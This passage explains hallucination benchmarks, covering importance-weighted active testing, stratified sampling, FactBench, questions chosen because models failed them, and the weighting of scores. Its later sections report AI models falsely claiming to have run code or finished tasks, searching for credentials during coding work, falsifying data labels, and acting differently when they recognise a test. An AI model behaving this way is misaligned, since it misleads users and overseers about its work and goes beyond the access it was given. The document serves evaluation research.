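Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, explain why the correction matters. Queries that look difficult are harder than average, so a plain average over them overstates the error rate. They remove this bias with importance weights, which count each result more if the query was unlikely to enter the sample. Suppose the tester checks $M$ queries from a pool of $N$. Let $y_m$ be 1 if the answer to the $m$-th query contains a hallucination and 0 otherwise. Let $r_m$ be that query's chance of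 selection at that step, divided by the average chance among the queries still in the pool. The estimate is

$$\hat H = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m\, y_m, \qquad v_m = 1 + \frac{1-r_m}{r_m}\cdot\frac{N-M}{N-m}$$

If all the remaining queries are equally likely to be selected at every step, $r_m$ is always 1, so every weight is 1 and the estimate is a plain average. Otherwise, queries with a below-average chance of selection get weights above 1, and those with an above-average chance get weights below 1.

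Ideally, the probability of picking a query is proportional to its error. If a tester knew which 66 queries in a pool of 1,000 lead to hallucinations and picked only among those at random, the first query checked would get a weight of 0.066, and the estimate would already be exactly 6.6%. In practice, testers don't know this in advance and rely on the surrogate's predictions, so the method is only as good as those predictions.

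When the predictions are wrong, very unequal weights make the estimate unstable. Suppose the pool has 10,000 queries, the tester checks 100, and the surrogate predicts such a low risk for one query that its chance of selection is a twentieth of the average. Its weight is then about 20. If the query is sampled and the answer contains a hallucination, that answer alone adds 20 percentage points to the estimated rate. If no such query is sampled, the estimate will probably be a little too low. These errors average out over many repetitions, but a single test can still give a misleading estimate.

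In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) tested simple classification tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative. They typically reduced the estimation error by 25% to 50% compared with random selection, and a surrogate with 7 billion parameters could guide the testing of a model with 70 billion. The method did poorly in one case, which they attributed to a large number of wrong labels in the dataset. Wrong labels are especially harmful on queries where the surrogate predicts that an error is unlikely, because those queries get the largest weights. In a hallucination benchmark, a grader that wrongly flags a sound answer to an easy question would distort the estimate in the same way.

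They also estimate the error from a single run by repeatedly resampling the weighted results. Their 95% confidence intervals for the error contained the true value 88% of the time, so the intervals are somewhat too narrow but still useful as a warning.

The method did worse when models had to write out their answers. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tried the same importance weights on four benchmarks, and the weights didn't beat random selection on any. A better measure of the surrogate's uncertainty didn't help. Liu and colleagues blame the weights, which magnify every case where the surrogate is confident and the tested model isn't.

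Liu and colleagues therefore returned to stratified sampling. They had the surrogate answer each question ten times and sorted the questions into five groups by how much the answers differed in meaning. They then used an approximate Neyman allocation, with a constant added so that no group got too few questions. On one benchmark, this method's mean squared error was 83.7% of the error from random selection. Equal numbers per group gave 90.9%, proportional numbers 91.4%, and a perfect Neyman allocation 82.8%.

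These gains are modest. A relative mean squared error of 83.7% means the typical error is about 9% smaller, and the method saved 15% to 28% of the labels across the four benchmarks. It has also been tested only on accuracy, not hallucination, and only on questions whose answers a program can check. But strata are the safer choice for a hallucination benchmark, because their main advantage over importance weights should carry over. The tester sets a minimum number of queries for each group, which limits how much a single answer can count.

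### Score weights by traffic, harm or failure rate

Statistics can settle the allocation once the tester has chosen the score weights, but choosing those weights takes a value judgment. Here are three sets of weights for the same chatbot and for the rival from the earlier example, which has hallucination rates of 5%, 15% and 25%:

| Weights based on | Everyday | Niche facts | Citations | Chatbot's score | Rival's score |
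|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 80.0% | 15.0% | 5.0% | 6.6% | 7.5% |
| Traffic and harm | 55.2% | 10.3% | 34.5% | 17.0% | 12.9% |
| The chatbot's failure rates | 3.2% | 32.3% | 64.5% | 32.3% | 21.1% |

Weights based on traffic treat every hallucination as equally bad, so an invented court case counts the same as a wrong release date for a film. They also give heavy users more influence, because someone who sends 200 queries a day counts as much as 200 people who send one each. And the score will hardly change if the chatbot becomes useless to a small group such as librarians.

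To include harm, the tester multiplies each category's traffic share by the estimated harm of a hallucination in that category, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. In the table, a hallucinated citation is assumed to be ten times as harmful as any other hallucination, which is enough to put the rival ahead.

Nobody can measure that factor of ten precisely, because an invented reference may waste a few minutes of a student's time or lose a lawyer a client. But the tester can calculate how large the factor must be to change the decision. If hallucinations in the other two categories are equally harmful, the rival becomes the better choice once a hallucinated citation is more than 2.2 times as harmful as one of those. People who would never agree on an exact factor may well agree that it is above 2.2.

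A cruder approach is to include only topics where mistakes are dangerous. *AdversaRiskQA* (2026) tests whether models detect false information that a user states confidently, and it covers only high-risk domains, which in effect gives every other domain zero weight. This avoids arguments about exact weights, but harm also varies within a domain. A wrong penicillin dose and a wrong year for penicillin's discovery are both medical errors, but only the wrong dose is likely to hurt anyone.

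The third set of weights is proportional to each category's hallucination rate. It treats a high rate as important in itself, regardless of how many people encounter the failures or how much harm they do. Traffic multiplied by failure rate is a better guide for reducing the number of hallucinations users see. That measure favors niche facts, which produce 45% of the chatbot's hallucinations even though citation requests have twice the hallucination rate.

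If the tester recalculates failure-based weights for each new version, the hallucination score can also rise when the model improves. Suppose the developer cuts the hallucination rate on niche facts from 20% to 10% and nothing else changes. Niche facts then get less weight and citations get more, so the score rises from 32.3% to 32.8%. To avoid this, the tester has to use the same weights for every version.

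The tester can put any set of weights into Neyman's formula in place of the traffic shares. With the weights that include harm, the formula would assign about 590 of the 1,000 queries to citations. The tester can also publish several scores from the same answers if each category has enough queries.

### FactBench

FactBench, from the University of Michigan, is a targeted benchmark built from real conversations. Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FactBench*, describe how they made it:

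1. **Collect prompts.** They took the first English message from each conversation in LMSYS-Chat-1M, the collection of chats from 2023 that Ren and colleagues also used. After removing duplicates and messages with redacted names, they had 294,333 prompts.
2. **Group by topic.** A clustering algorithm sorted the prompts into 382 topics. It couldn't place 48.5% of them, and the team discarded those.
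3. **Filter.** A language model kept prompts whose answers a web search could verify, which left about 70,000. Two models then rated how clear, general, interesting and feasible each prompt was, and about 4,200 passed.
4. **Score the answers.** An automatic grader called VERIFY split the original answers into claims and marked each as supported, unsupported or undecidable.
5. **Select.** The team kept the 1,000 prompts with the highest hallucination scores, apart from some that it removed by hand.

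The hallucination score in step 4 is

$$\frac{U + 0.5\,D}{\sqrt{V}}$$

where $U$ is the number of unsupported claims, $D$ the number of undecidable ones and $V$ the number of checkable claims in the answer. Undecidable claims count half because people who checked 570 of them found 57% to be true.

The square root is a more questionable choice. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues use it so that a long answer's many correct claims don't obscure its errors. But an answer with 2 unsupported claims out of 4 scores 1, the same as an answer with 10 out of 100. At the same hallucination rate, a longer answer always scores higher, so the selection favors prompts that lead to long answers. This may be one reason travel itineraries are the largest topic, at 8.9% of the benchmark, ahead of medical questions at 6.5% and recipes at 4.9%.

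FactBench's filters also work against its purpose. Requests for rare details are the best-supported trigger of hallucination, and two of the filters are the steps most likely to remove them. The team discarded prompts that didn't fit a cluster, in order to remove very specific requests, and then favored prompts of interest to a broad audience. FactBench therefore targets the common requests on which models hallucinated most.

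Of the prompts, 532 are labeled Hard, 332 Moderate and 136 Easy, depending on which model gave the original answer. The strongest models in the collection, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, answered the Hard prompts, and Vicuna-13B answered most of the Easy ones. The idea is that a prompt on which even GPT-4 hallucinated is probably difficult, while a weak model can hallucinate on almost anything.

Later models did score lower on the Hard tier. VERIFY marked 91.6% of the claims in GPT-4o's answers as supported on Easy prompts, 80.7% on Moderate and 75.7% on Hard. The other models showed the same decline, and so did scores from three other graders. Part of the decline may come from the filter in step 3, which required a perfect rating for Easy prompts but let Hard ones pass with 4 out of 5. Some Hard prompts may therefore be less clear or less general, which could lower the scores by itself.

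In the reported scores, undecidable claims count fully against a model, although most of the ones people checked were true. This affects the ranking of Llama 3.1 405B, which came out slightly below the smaller 70B version in every tier even though it made fewer unsupported claims. The 405B model used more words like "solid" and "well-known", which VERIFY tends to mark as undecidable.

Reweighting FactBench can't recover the natural hallucination rate, because importance weights divide by each prompt's probability of selection, which was zero for prompts below the cutoff. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues could have made reweighting possible by adding a random sample of the other 69,000 verifiable prompts, which would at least have allowed an estimate for that pool.

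The planned yearly updates would add prompts from newer conversations, drop old ones on the same topics and rescore everything with the latest models. However, the version Fatahi Bayat and colleagues published at a conference in July 2025 still has 1,000 prompts on 150 topics. In May 2025, the files on Hugging Face's *factbench* page, which hosts the leaderboard, were about six months old.

The group has since built a successor, FactRBench, which Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *VeriFact*. It keeps 649 of the FactBench prompts, drops open-ended ones such as a request for the ten best restaurants in Tokyo, and adds 447 questions that people asked on Reddit after January 2024. It also measures how many of the relevant facts an answer includes, so a model can't do well just by saying very little. But more than half of its prompts come from the FactBench selection, which reflects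 where the chatbots of 2023 hallucinated. A developer could reuse the method in 2026, but would need to run it on recent conversations with current models to find the prompts where those models hallucinate.

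## Tests built from questions that models got wrong

FactBench consists of prompts on which chatbots had already hallucinated. This is failure selection, which means keeping a question in a test because some model answered it wrongly. It lets testers make a hard test without a theory of what triggers hallucination. But it makes the model whose wrong answers were used to choose the questions look worse than equally good rivals. This matters because OpenAI now reports results from such tests when it releases new models.

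### How failure selection entered hallucination tests

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) built *TruthfulQA* to test whether language models repeat popular misconceptions, such as the idea that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. They wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly and tested them on the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. After sampling several answers to each question, they dropped the questions that GPT-3 consistently got right, which left 437 "filtered" questions. They then used what they had learned about GPT-3's weaknesses to write 380 "unfiltered" questions, without testing them on the model. The benchmark contains all 817 questions.

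*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built SimpleQA. A human trainer wrote each question and then looked at four answers to it from OpenAI models. If all four were correct, the trainer had to write a different question. For most of the project, the four answers came from versions of GPT-4. Near the end, one came from GPT-3.5, to make the questions slightly easier. A second trainer answered each question independently, and the question stayed only if the two trainers agreed.

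The rule requires only one of the four models to be wrong, so it admits questions that the models usually answer correctly. If each model has an 80% chance of answering a question correctly, and their errors are independent, there is a 59% chance that at least one of them gets it wrong.

*HaluEval-Wild* (Zhu, Yang and Sun, 2024) takes real queries from ShareGPT, a collection of user-shared chats, and filters them with Alpaca, a small open model from 2023. It sorts the queries into five types and provides reference answers that GPT-4 wrote using retrieved documents. The filtering biases the benchmark against Alpaca, but this does little harm because few people would now choose between Alpaca and another chatbot. The larger problem is that a weak model is a poor filter for difficulty, as the FactBench team recognized when it sorted its prompts into tiers.

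### Two equally good models

Suppose models A and B answer the same 1,000 questions. Both get 100 wrong, A alone gets another 100 wrong, B alone gets a different 100 wrong, and both get the remaining 700 right. The models are equally good, but their scores depend on which questions the tester keeps:

| Questions in the test | Number | A's error rate | B's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 20% | 20% |
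| Those A got wrong | 200 | 100% | 50% |
| Those B got wrong | 200 | 50% | 100% |
| Those at least one got wrong | 300 | 67% | 67% |

A test made of the questions that model A got wrong contains every question on which A did worse than model B and none on which B did worse than A. B looks twice as good as A on this test, but A would look twice as good as B on a test made of B's failures.

The results for TruthfulQA contain a real case of this. Lin and colleagues gave each answer a truth score, which counts "I have no comment" as true. They report the average for all questions and for the unfiltered ones, from which the average for the filtered ones follows:

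| Model | Filtered questions | Unfiltered questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B (used as the filter) | 14.4 | 28.4 | 20.9 |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 21.7 | 25.8 | 23.6 |
| GPT-J 6B | 23.8 | 28.7 | 26.1 |

The large GPT-3 matches GPT-J, an open model of similar design, on the unfiltered questions but scores nine points below it on the filtered ones. GPT-3's score is 14 points lower on the filtered questions than on the unfiltered ones, a gap that is under five points for most of the other models.

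The filter also affects the paper's best-known finding, that larger models are less truthful. The largest GPT-3 does worse than the 6.7B version on the full test but better on the unfiltered questions. The broader trend still holds on the unfiltered questions, where the smallest GPT-3 scores 37.8, well above the largest. It also holds in the GPT-Neo/J family, which was not used for filtering. Scores there fall from 38.4 for the smallest model to 28.7 for the largest. Lin and colleagues also turned each question into ordinary trivia by changing one to three words. The largest models did well on these versions, so odd phrasing probably doesn't explain the failures.

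Failure selection is also difficult to repeat. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) describes an attempt to write new questions matching TruthfulQA's, to check whether models do better on the public ones. Recreating the filtered part would have required the same version of GPT-3, which was no longer available, so the researchers used only the unfiltered part. A tester who filters with a model should therefore keep the model's answers and the rejected questions.

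### Chance failures and blind spots

Some failures are due to chance, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Suppose model A always fails 100 of the 1,000 questions and fails each of another 200 half the time. In one run it will fail about 200 questions. If the tester keeps those and runs A on them again, A will fail the same 100 and about 50 of the others, an error rate of about 75%. Model B's error rate will stay at about 50%, because the tester didn't use B's answers to select the questions.

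Rerunning A therefore halves B's apparent lead, from 50 points to 25. A developer who skips the rerun and uses the old model's original answers gives it an error rate of 100%, because the test contains only questions it got wrong. Even an identical copy of the old model would then seem to make 25% fewer errors.

The remaining 25 points come from A's blind spots, the questions it fails reliably. More runs can't remove this part of the bias, because these failures aren't due to chance. The bias arises because a test built from A's failures leaves out the blind spots of B that A doesn't share.

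The remedy is to build the test from every question that at least one of the compared models got wrong, as in the last row of the first table. This removes only questions that every model answered correctly, so all the error rates rise by the same factor and the ranking stays the same. The tester can recover the original rate by multiplying 67% by the fraction of questions kept, 300/1,000, which gives 20%. If the models answer partly at random, the tester should run each one several times before deciding which questions to remove.

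Pooling makes the comparison fair only among the models in the pool. Suppose a third model, C, also fails 200 of the 1,000 questions, including 50 that both A and B got right. C's error rate on the pooled test is 150/300, or 50%, so it seems better than A and B. A public benchmark built this way will tend to favor models released after it.

### A revision of SimpleQA

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) moved from using one developer's models toward using a pool of models. The Google team found that SimpleQA was repetitive, with 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded and several that asked for the South Park episode in which something happens. They suspect that the trainers who wrote the questions had the wrong incentives. A trainer who has to keep writing questions until a model fails has good reason to reuse a type of question that has worked before.

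They cut the 4,326 questions to 1,000 in several steps:

1. They removed questions that shared a source or closely resembled another question, which left 2,664.
2. They removed questions whose sources belonged to publishers that restrict how AI companies use their sites, which left 1,855.
3. They balanced the types of answer and the topics, which left 1,218.
4. They removed questions with ambiguous answers or conflicting sources, which left 1,073.
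5. They dropped 73 questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered correctly.

They also used those three models in earlier steps. For example, when several questions shared a source, they kept one that all three models had got wrong, if there was one.

In the last step, selecting for failures lowered scores mechanically. Gemini 2.5 Pro's main score on the benchmark fell from 58.4 to 55.6, about what one would expect from removing 73 correct answers. The main score combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly.

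The average score across 13 models is almost the same on the new test as on the original, but some models' scores changed. GPT-4o, one of the three filter models, scored 3.5 points lower. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, successors to another filter model, scored 4.0 and 4.4 points lower. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 2.9 points higher. As a result, Claude Sonnet 4 went from 2.6 points ahead of o4-mini to 4.7 points behind it.

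These are the only statistically significant changes, and they are what one would expect from using Claude as a filter alongside OpenAI's models. But Haas and colleagues also corrected answers and changed the mix of topics, so the filter may not be the only cause. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the successor to the third filter model, lost only 1.4 points. The revision also shows no sign of having favored Google, since Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over GPT-5 shrank from 4.6 points to 3.3.

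### Flawed questions

Selecting questions that models got wrong tends to collect flawed questions, as AutoBencher's search for hard topics does. If the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidate questions have a wrong key, and a model answers 70% of the other 980 correctly. It will fail 294 sound questions and seem to fail the 20 flawed ones, so the share of flawed questions rises from 2% among the candidates to 6.4% in the selected test.

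SimpleQA may show this effect. Wei and colleagues had a third trainer answer 1,000 of its questions and estimated that about 3% were flawed. Haas and colleagues filtered the questions over several rounds that favored difficult ones, then removed 145 of the remaining 1,218 (12%) as ambiguous or conflicting. They may have applied a stricter standard, but the fourfold difference suggests that favoring difficult questions had concentrated the flawed ones. Checking the answers again after selecting the failures is therefore more useful than checking them only before.

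### How the choice of filter changes the ranking

The most systematic test of selecting questions that models got wrong predates modern chatbots. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four language-understanding datasets with each of 18 models in turn and compared the resulting model rankings. Two of the datasets test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and the other two contain multiple-choice questions that need common sense.

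Their filter trains many simple classifiers on random subsets of the data, using a model's internal representation of each question as input. It removes the questions that most of these classifiers get right, rather than those the model itself answers correctly, and repeats this until few easy questions are left.

Filtering with a stronger model generally lowered every model's score. On one of the sentence datasets, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. Models did especially badly when they were built from the same base model as the filter. Even when Phang and colleagues ignored those cases, the ranking changed with the choice of filter. The filters also kept a disproportionate number of questions on which human annotators had disagreed.

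Part of the instability may be noise, as Phang and colleagues acknowledge. When all the models score between 35% and 45%, close to the score of about 33% expected from guessing, a few questions can change their ranking. On the multiple-choice datasets, where scores stayed further above chance, the stronger models still tended to rank higher, though not in a consistent order.

These were small models, each trained for one task, so the size of the effects is a poor guide to hallucination tests of chatbots in 2026. But the mechanism doesn't depend on model size, and TruthfulQA shows a similar penalty for the filter model. Phang and colleagues also found similar results in smaller experiments on two datasets that people had written to fool particular models. They don't reject failure selection, but they ask researchers to consider these problems before using it to compare models.

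### Different without being better

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object to the incentives created by selecting questions that a particular model (the filter model) got wrong. A developer can top such a test with a model that makes fewer errors than the filter model, or with one that makes just as many but different errors. The scores don't distinguish the two, because the test leaves out the questions that only the new model gets wrong. Bowman and Dahl call the second outcome "different without being better", and suggest that a developer could pursue it by avoiding the filter model's training data.

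They also worry that the test loses coverage. If the filter model has mastered a skill, the test contains few questions that need it, so a later model can get worse at that skill without scoring lower. In a hallucination test, a new model could begin inventing facts in a category where the filter model was reliable, and the test might not detect it.

The best argument for building tests from questions that models got wrong is that hard tests need fewer questions, a premise Bowman and Dahl accept. Cutting an error rate from 20% to 19% is the same relative improvement as cutting it from 2% to 1.9%, but they say detecting the second change takes two orders of magnitude more data. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives only about 12 times as much, but even that is a lot of extra work when someone has to check every answer. However, Bowman and Dahl want tests to be made hard in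 some way other than selecting the questions one model got wrong.

They also suggest that developers hold occasional competitions in which, for each of several systems, people look for valid questions that it gets wrong. The score would reflect how hard those questions are to find. If participants need an average of five attempts to make model A hallucinate and ten to make model B hallucinate, B does better, and neither model's failures determine which questions the other is asked. This would suit hallucination well, as long as participants try equally hard with both models and write questions that real users might ask.

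### Conversations that ChatGPT users flagged

In 2026, OpenAI applied failure selection to its own traffic by testing models on flagged ChatGPT conversations, after removing details that could identify users. This test appears in the April system card for GPT-5.5 and in Astra's. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published in May, describes two more sets of prompts, one representative of fact-heavy ChatGPT conversations and the other made up of difficult medical, legal and financial questions. For all three sets, a grading model with web access looks for factual errors, and OpenAI reports error rates at both the claim and response level.

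These are the results on flagged conversations:

| New model | Compared with | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April) | GPT-5.4 | Claims 23% more likely to be correct; responses contain an error 3% less often |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (May) | GPT-5.3 Instant | Significant improvement |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.5 Instant | Error rates roughly 60% lower |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | GPT-5.5 Instant | Error rates roughly 30% lower |
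| GPT-6 Astra (September) | GPT-5.6 Sol | Substantially fewer errors; significantly less likely to repeat the flagged error |

OpenAI's warning that the error rates on these conversations "should not be interpreted as hallucination rates observed in production" also applies to improvements in those rates. A 60% fall in errors on conversations that went wrong before doesn't mean users will see 60% fewer hallucinations, because the new model may improve less, or not at all, on other conversations.

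Measuring how often Astra repeats the flagged error takes little work, because it requires checking only one claim. But a developer can lower that rate by correcting the flagged errors in training, even if the model learns nothing else. The rate is more useful alongside OpenAI's other measure, the share of responses with any error. A new model that repeats few old errors but makes as many errors overall is different without being better, in Bowman and Dahl's phrase. Astra improved on both measures, which is evidence that it didn't just exchange old mistakes for new ones in these conversations.

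### More claims, more chances to be wrong

The two figures for GPT-5.5 seem to conflict. OpenAI explains that GPT-5.5 makes more factual claims per response than GPT-5.4, so each response has more chances to contain an error. If an answer has $n$ claims and each has a chance $e$ of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is

$$1-(1-e)^n$$

If errors are independent, an answer with 8 claims and an error rate of 5% per claim has a 33.7% chance of containing at least one error. With 10 claims and an error rate of 4%, the chance is 33.5%. The share of false claims falls by a fifth, but a user is about as likely as before to get an answer with an error in it. Real errors tend to cluster in the same answers, which lowers both percentages, but adding claims still raises the chance of an error.

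OpenAI's wording is also ambiguous. Taken literally, "23% more likely to be factually correct" implies that at most about 81% of the claims in GPT-5.4's answers were correct. OpenAI may instead mean that the share of false claims fell by 23%.

In the example, the longer answers are arguably better because they contain an average of 9.6 true claims instead of 7.6, with the same 0.4 false claims. But that depends on whether the user wanted the two extra facts. If a model added two obvious truths, such as that Paris is the capital of France, to the same eight claims, its claim-level rate would fall from 5% to 4% even though it hadn't corrected any errors.

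The response-level rate would not change in that case, which is a good reason to report both rates. GPT-5.5's response-level rate fell by only 3%, so padding could account for much of its claim-level improvement. OpenAI already adjusts for a similar problem in HealthBench, its test of health advice. It lowers a model's score when the answers are long, because length can raise the score without making an answer more useful. For hallucination, it could report the average number of false claims and total claims per answer.

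### A small edge for new models

In *GPT 5.5* (2026), a review of the system card, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that testing on flagged conversations should in theory give "a small edge to any new model", because the old model failed on them. He notes that GPT-5.5 makes more claims, which has the opposite effect on the response-level rate, and is unsure whether the result represents a general improvement.

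His doubt is reasonable for GPT-5.5. If GPT-5.4 made an error in 70% of the flagged conversations, a 3% reduction would bring the rate to about 68%. Selection alone could easily produce a difference that small. The extra claims might also hide a larger improvement, so the response-level figure is weak evidence either way.

The size of the advantage depends on which models made the flagged errors, and OpenAI says only that they were "prior models". If all the errors came from GPT-5.4, the comparison is unfair to GPT-5.4, just as the test of A's failures was unfair to A. If they came from much older models, neither GPT-5.4 nor GPT-5.5 has much of an advantage, because the test wasn't built from either model's errors.

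The August results allow a rough check of how much a newer model benefits when prompts are chosen because an earlier model failed on them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that Sol's error rates were about 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets of prompts, and that Luna's were about 30% lower on both the flagged conversations and the factuality-heavy prompts. OpenAI didn't use model failures to select the factuality-heavy prompts, so if the benefit were large, the improvement should have been noticeably bigger on the flagged conversations. It apparently wasn't, though rounding could hide a difference of several points. This suggests that either the benefit is small or most of the flags predate GPT-5.5 Instant. The results are good evidence that GPT-5.6 improved on factual questions, but they don't show that the comparison of GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 was fair.

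After a release, OpenAI could measure the edge by testing in both directions. Once users have flagged errors by the new model, it can run the old model on those conversations as well. For two models A and B,

$$\frac{\text{B's error rate on A's failures}}{\text{A's error rate on B's failures}} = \frac{\text{B's overall error rate}}{\text{A's overall error rate}}$$

Suppose model A fails 200 of 1,000 questions, model B fails 100, and they share 50 of these failures. B then fails 25% of the questions A failed, and A fails 50% of the questions B failed. Dividing 25% by 50% gives the correct result that B makes half as many errors as A. The method also works when some failures are due to chance, as long as each model gives fresh answers.

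Testing the old and new models on each other's failures requires that both sets of failures come from the same mix of queries and that the flagged errors are typical of each model's errors. Users may ask a new model harder questions, so OpenAI would need to match the conversations by category. Even an approximate version of this test would be more informative than a test on the old model's failures alone.

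### Errors that users never notice

No version of this test can correct for errors that nobody flags. Suppose an old model made 1,000 obvious errors and 1,000 subtle ones, each in a different conversation. If users flag 10% of the obvious errors and 1% of the subtle ones, the test will contain 100 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones. A new model that avoids half of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones will repeat 60 of the 110, a reduction of 45%, although the reduction across all 2,000 errors is only 25%.

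Subtle errors probably include the many real references that, as Fan and colleagues found, don't support the claims attached to them.

Checking flagged conversations for any error helps a little, because the grader can find subtle errors in them that the user missed. The factuality-heavy prompts help more, because they don't depend on a user noticing anything. But both methods still depend on the grader catching subtle errors, and the grader may miss the same false claims that the user missed.

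## What a targeted benchmark can hide

Even a fair comparison with a reliable grader can mislead a developer who looks only at a targeted score. Suppose a developer plans to replace model A, the chatbot from the earlier examples, with model B. Like the rival in those examples, B does better on niche facts and citations but worse on everyday questions:

| Query category | A's rate | B's rate | A's hallucinated answers per 10,000 queries | B's hallucinated answers per 10,000 queries |
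|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 2% | 6% | 160 | 480 |
| Niche facts | 20% | 15% | 300 | 225 |
| Requests for citations | 40% | 30% | 200 | 150 |
| All real use (natural rate) | **6.6%** | **8.6%** | 660 | 855 |
| Targeted score (weights 10/45/45) | **27.2%** | **20.9%** | | |

B looks like a clear improvement on the targeted test, but in real use it would give users 30% more hallucinated answers. B scores better on any test where everyday questions get less than about 65% of the weight and niche facts and citations split the rest equally.

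### Small rises in large categories

Publishing the category rates beside the score may not reveal the problem. A targeted test of 1,000 queries with these weights would contain about 100 everyday questions, on which A would hallucinate about twice and B about six times. There is roughly a 10% chance that B would do no worse than A on these questions, and a standard significance test would usually miss the difference. A representative sample of 1,000 would contain 800 everyday questions, with about 16 hallucinated answers from A and 48 from B, a difference that is hard to overlook.

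The average coding result that Fan and colleagues report for *HALLUHARD* may hide a harmful effect. Their coding questions are split about evenly between four programming languages. Reasoning cut GPT-5's hallucination rate on coding by 9.1 points overall but raised it by 6 points in Python, so it must have cut the rate in the other three languages by about 14 points on average. Python is much more widely used than Scala or Elixir. If Python made up more than about 70% of a company's coding queries, these figures imply that turning on reasoning would increase the overall hallucination rate on the company's queries. The rise in Python may be due to chance, but the benchmark's average would be the same if it were real.

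A clearer example involves misbehavior in coding tasks rather than hallucination. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff's work and had a monitor flag misbehavior. Low-severity flags fell from 19.46% of tasks with Sol to 13.62% with Astra, but flags for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys, became more frequent. The total alone would have hidden that increase, but OpenAI could find it because it tracks misbehavior by category, and it had recently raised the number of categories from 6 to 11.

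Removing questions that have become too easy also reduces their weight to zero. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000, partly because the company removed saturated ones. This helps to separate the leading models, but new hallucinations on the removed questions no longer affect the score, which is the loss of coverage that worries Bowman and Dahl.

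### False reports of work

Some hallucinations don't fit any category on a tester's list. Chatbots can now run code, search the web and edit files, and they tell users what they have done. "I ran the tests and they all passed" is a hallucination if the chatbot never ran them.

A benchmark of factual questions rarely elicits such claims because the model has no work to report. Most of the graders described earlier couldn't check them anyway. A web search can confirm the date of a court decision, but it can't show whether a model ran a test on someone's code. The grader needs a record of the model's actions to check that.

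In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), the nonprofit research lab Transluce tested a version of OpenAI's o3 that had no tool for running code. The model still often claimed to have run Python programs. When users questioned these claims, it sometimes invented more details to defend them, such as a laptop on which it had supposedly run the code.

A model can improve at answering factual questions while making more false claims about its own work. On conversations that ChatGPT users flagged, GPT-5.5 made fewer factual errors than GPT-5.4. But according to *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*, a newsletter article, the testing company Apollo Research found that GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, up from 7% for GPT-5.4. This is a second-hand account of a single task, so it is weak evidence of how often users encounter such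 lies. Still, a developer who tested only factual questions would have had no reason to suspect the increase.

OpenAI's system card for Astra includes two tests for false reports. One uses coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty. OpenAI counts how often the model misrepresents its work in the final message, for instance by falsely claiming that it completed an action, checked a result or is still working in the background. In the other, the model gets a task that would normally need a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. The model fails if it doesn't acknowledge this in its final message.

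At maximum reasoning effort, Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as Astra and failed to mention the broken search tool ten times as often. These are large improvements, but OpenAI's text gives only the ratios, and the actual rates appear only in charts. A tenfold reduction could mean a fall from 50% to 5%, which would matter to most users, or from 1% to 0.1%, which few would notice.

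Both tests are also targeted benchmarks and have the same limits. OpenAI ran them without the standard instructions that its products use to discourage deception, and it warns that the rate on the coding tasks won't match the rate in production. The test with the broken search tool covers a situation that an ordinary hallucination test with search would miss, because the search tool works in the ordinary test.

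Models may also behave better when they recognize a test. In Apollo's simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. But at maximum effort, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 50.6% of Apollo's samples, so Apollo doesn't regard the low rates of misbehavior as substantial evidence about how the model would act elsewhere. In OpenAI's simulation with real coding tasks, the rate of such awareness was 9.6%. The two tests differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but models plausibly recognize contrived tasks more easily than ordinary work, and targeted tests of false reports tend to be contrived.

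### Declining too often

In the first section's example, engineers who halve the hallucination rate on citation requests lower the targeted score from 27.2% to 18.2%. Because the score counts only hallucinations, they could get the same result without improving the chatbot's answers, by making it decline half of all citation requests at random. Its hallucination rate on citation requests would fall from 40% to 20%, but the share it answered without a hallucination would also fall, from 60% to 30%.

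*AA-Omniscience* tries to address this by also rewarding correct answers. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the natural sciences and mathematics. A program writes short-answer questions from authoritative sources, revises or removes ambiguous ones, and tests them on models from many developers to make sure they are hard. The questions are therefore still chosen partly because models get them wrong, though the choice depends on a pool of models rather than one.

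The models get no documents or tools and are told to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model then grades each answer as correct, partly correct, wrong or not attempted. On a question about the heating value of coal coke, for example, 24.8 is correct, 25 is partly correct and 28.0 is wrong.

With $c$ correct answers, $p$ partly correct, $i$ wrong and $a$ abstentions, the main score is

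$$\text{Index} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

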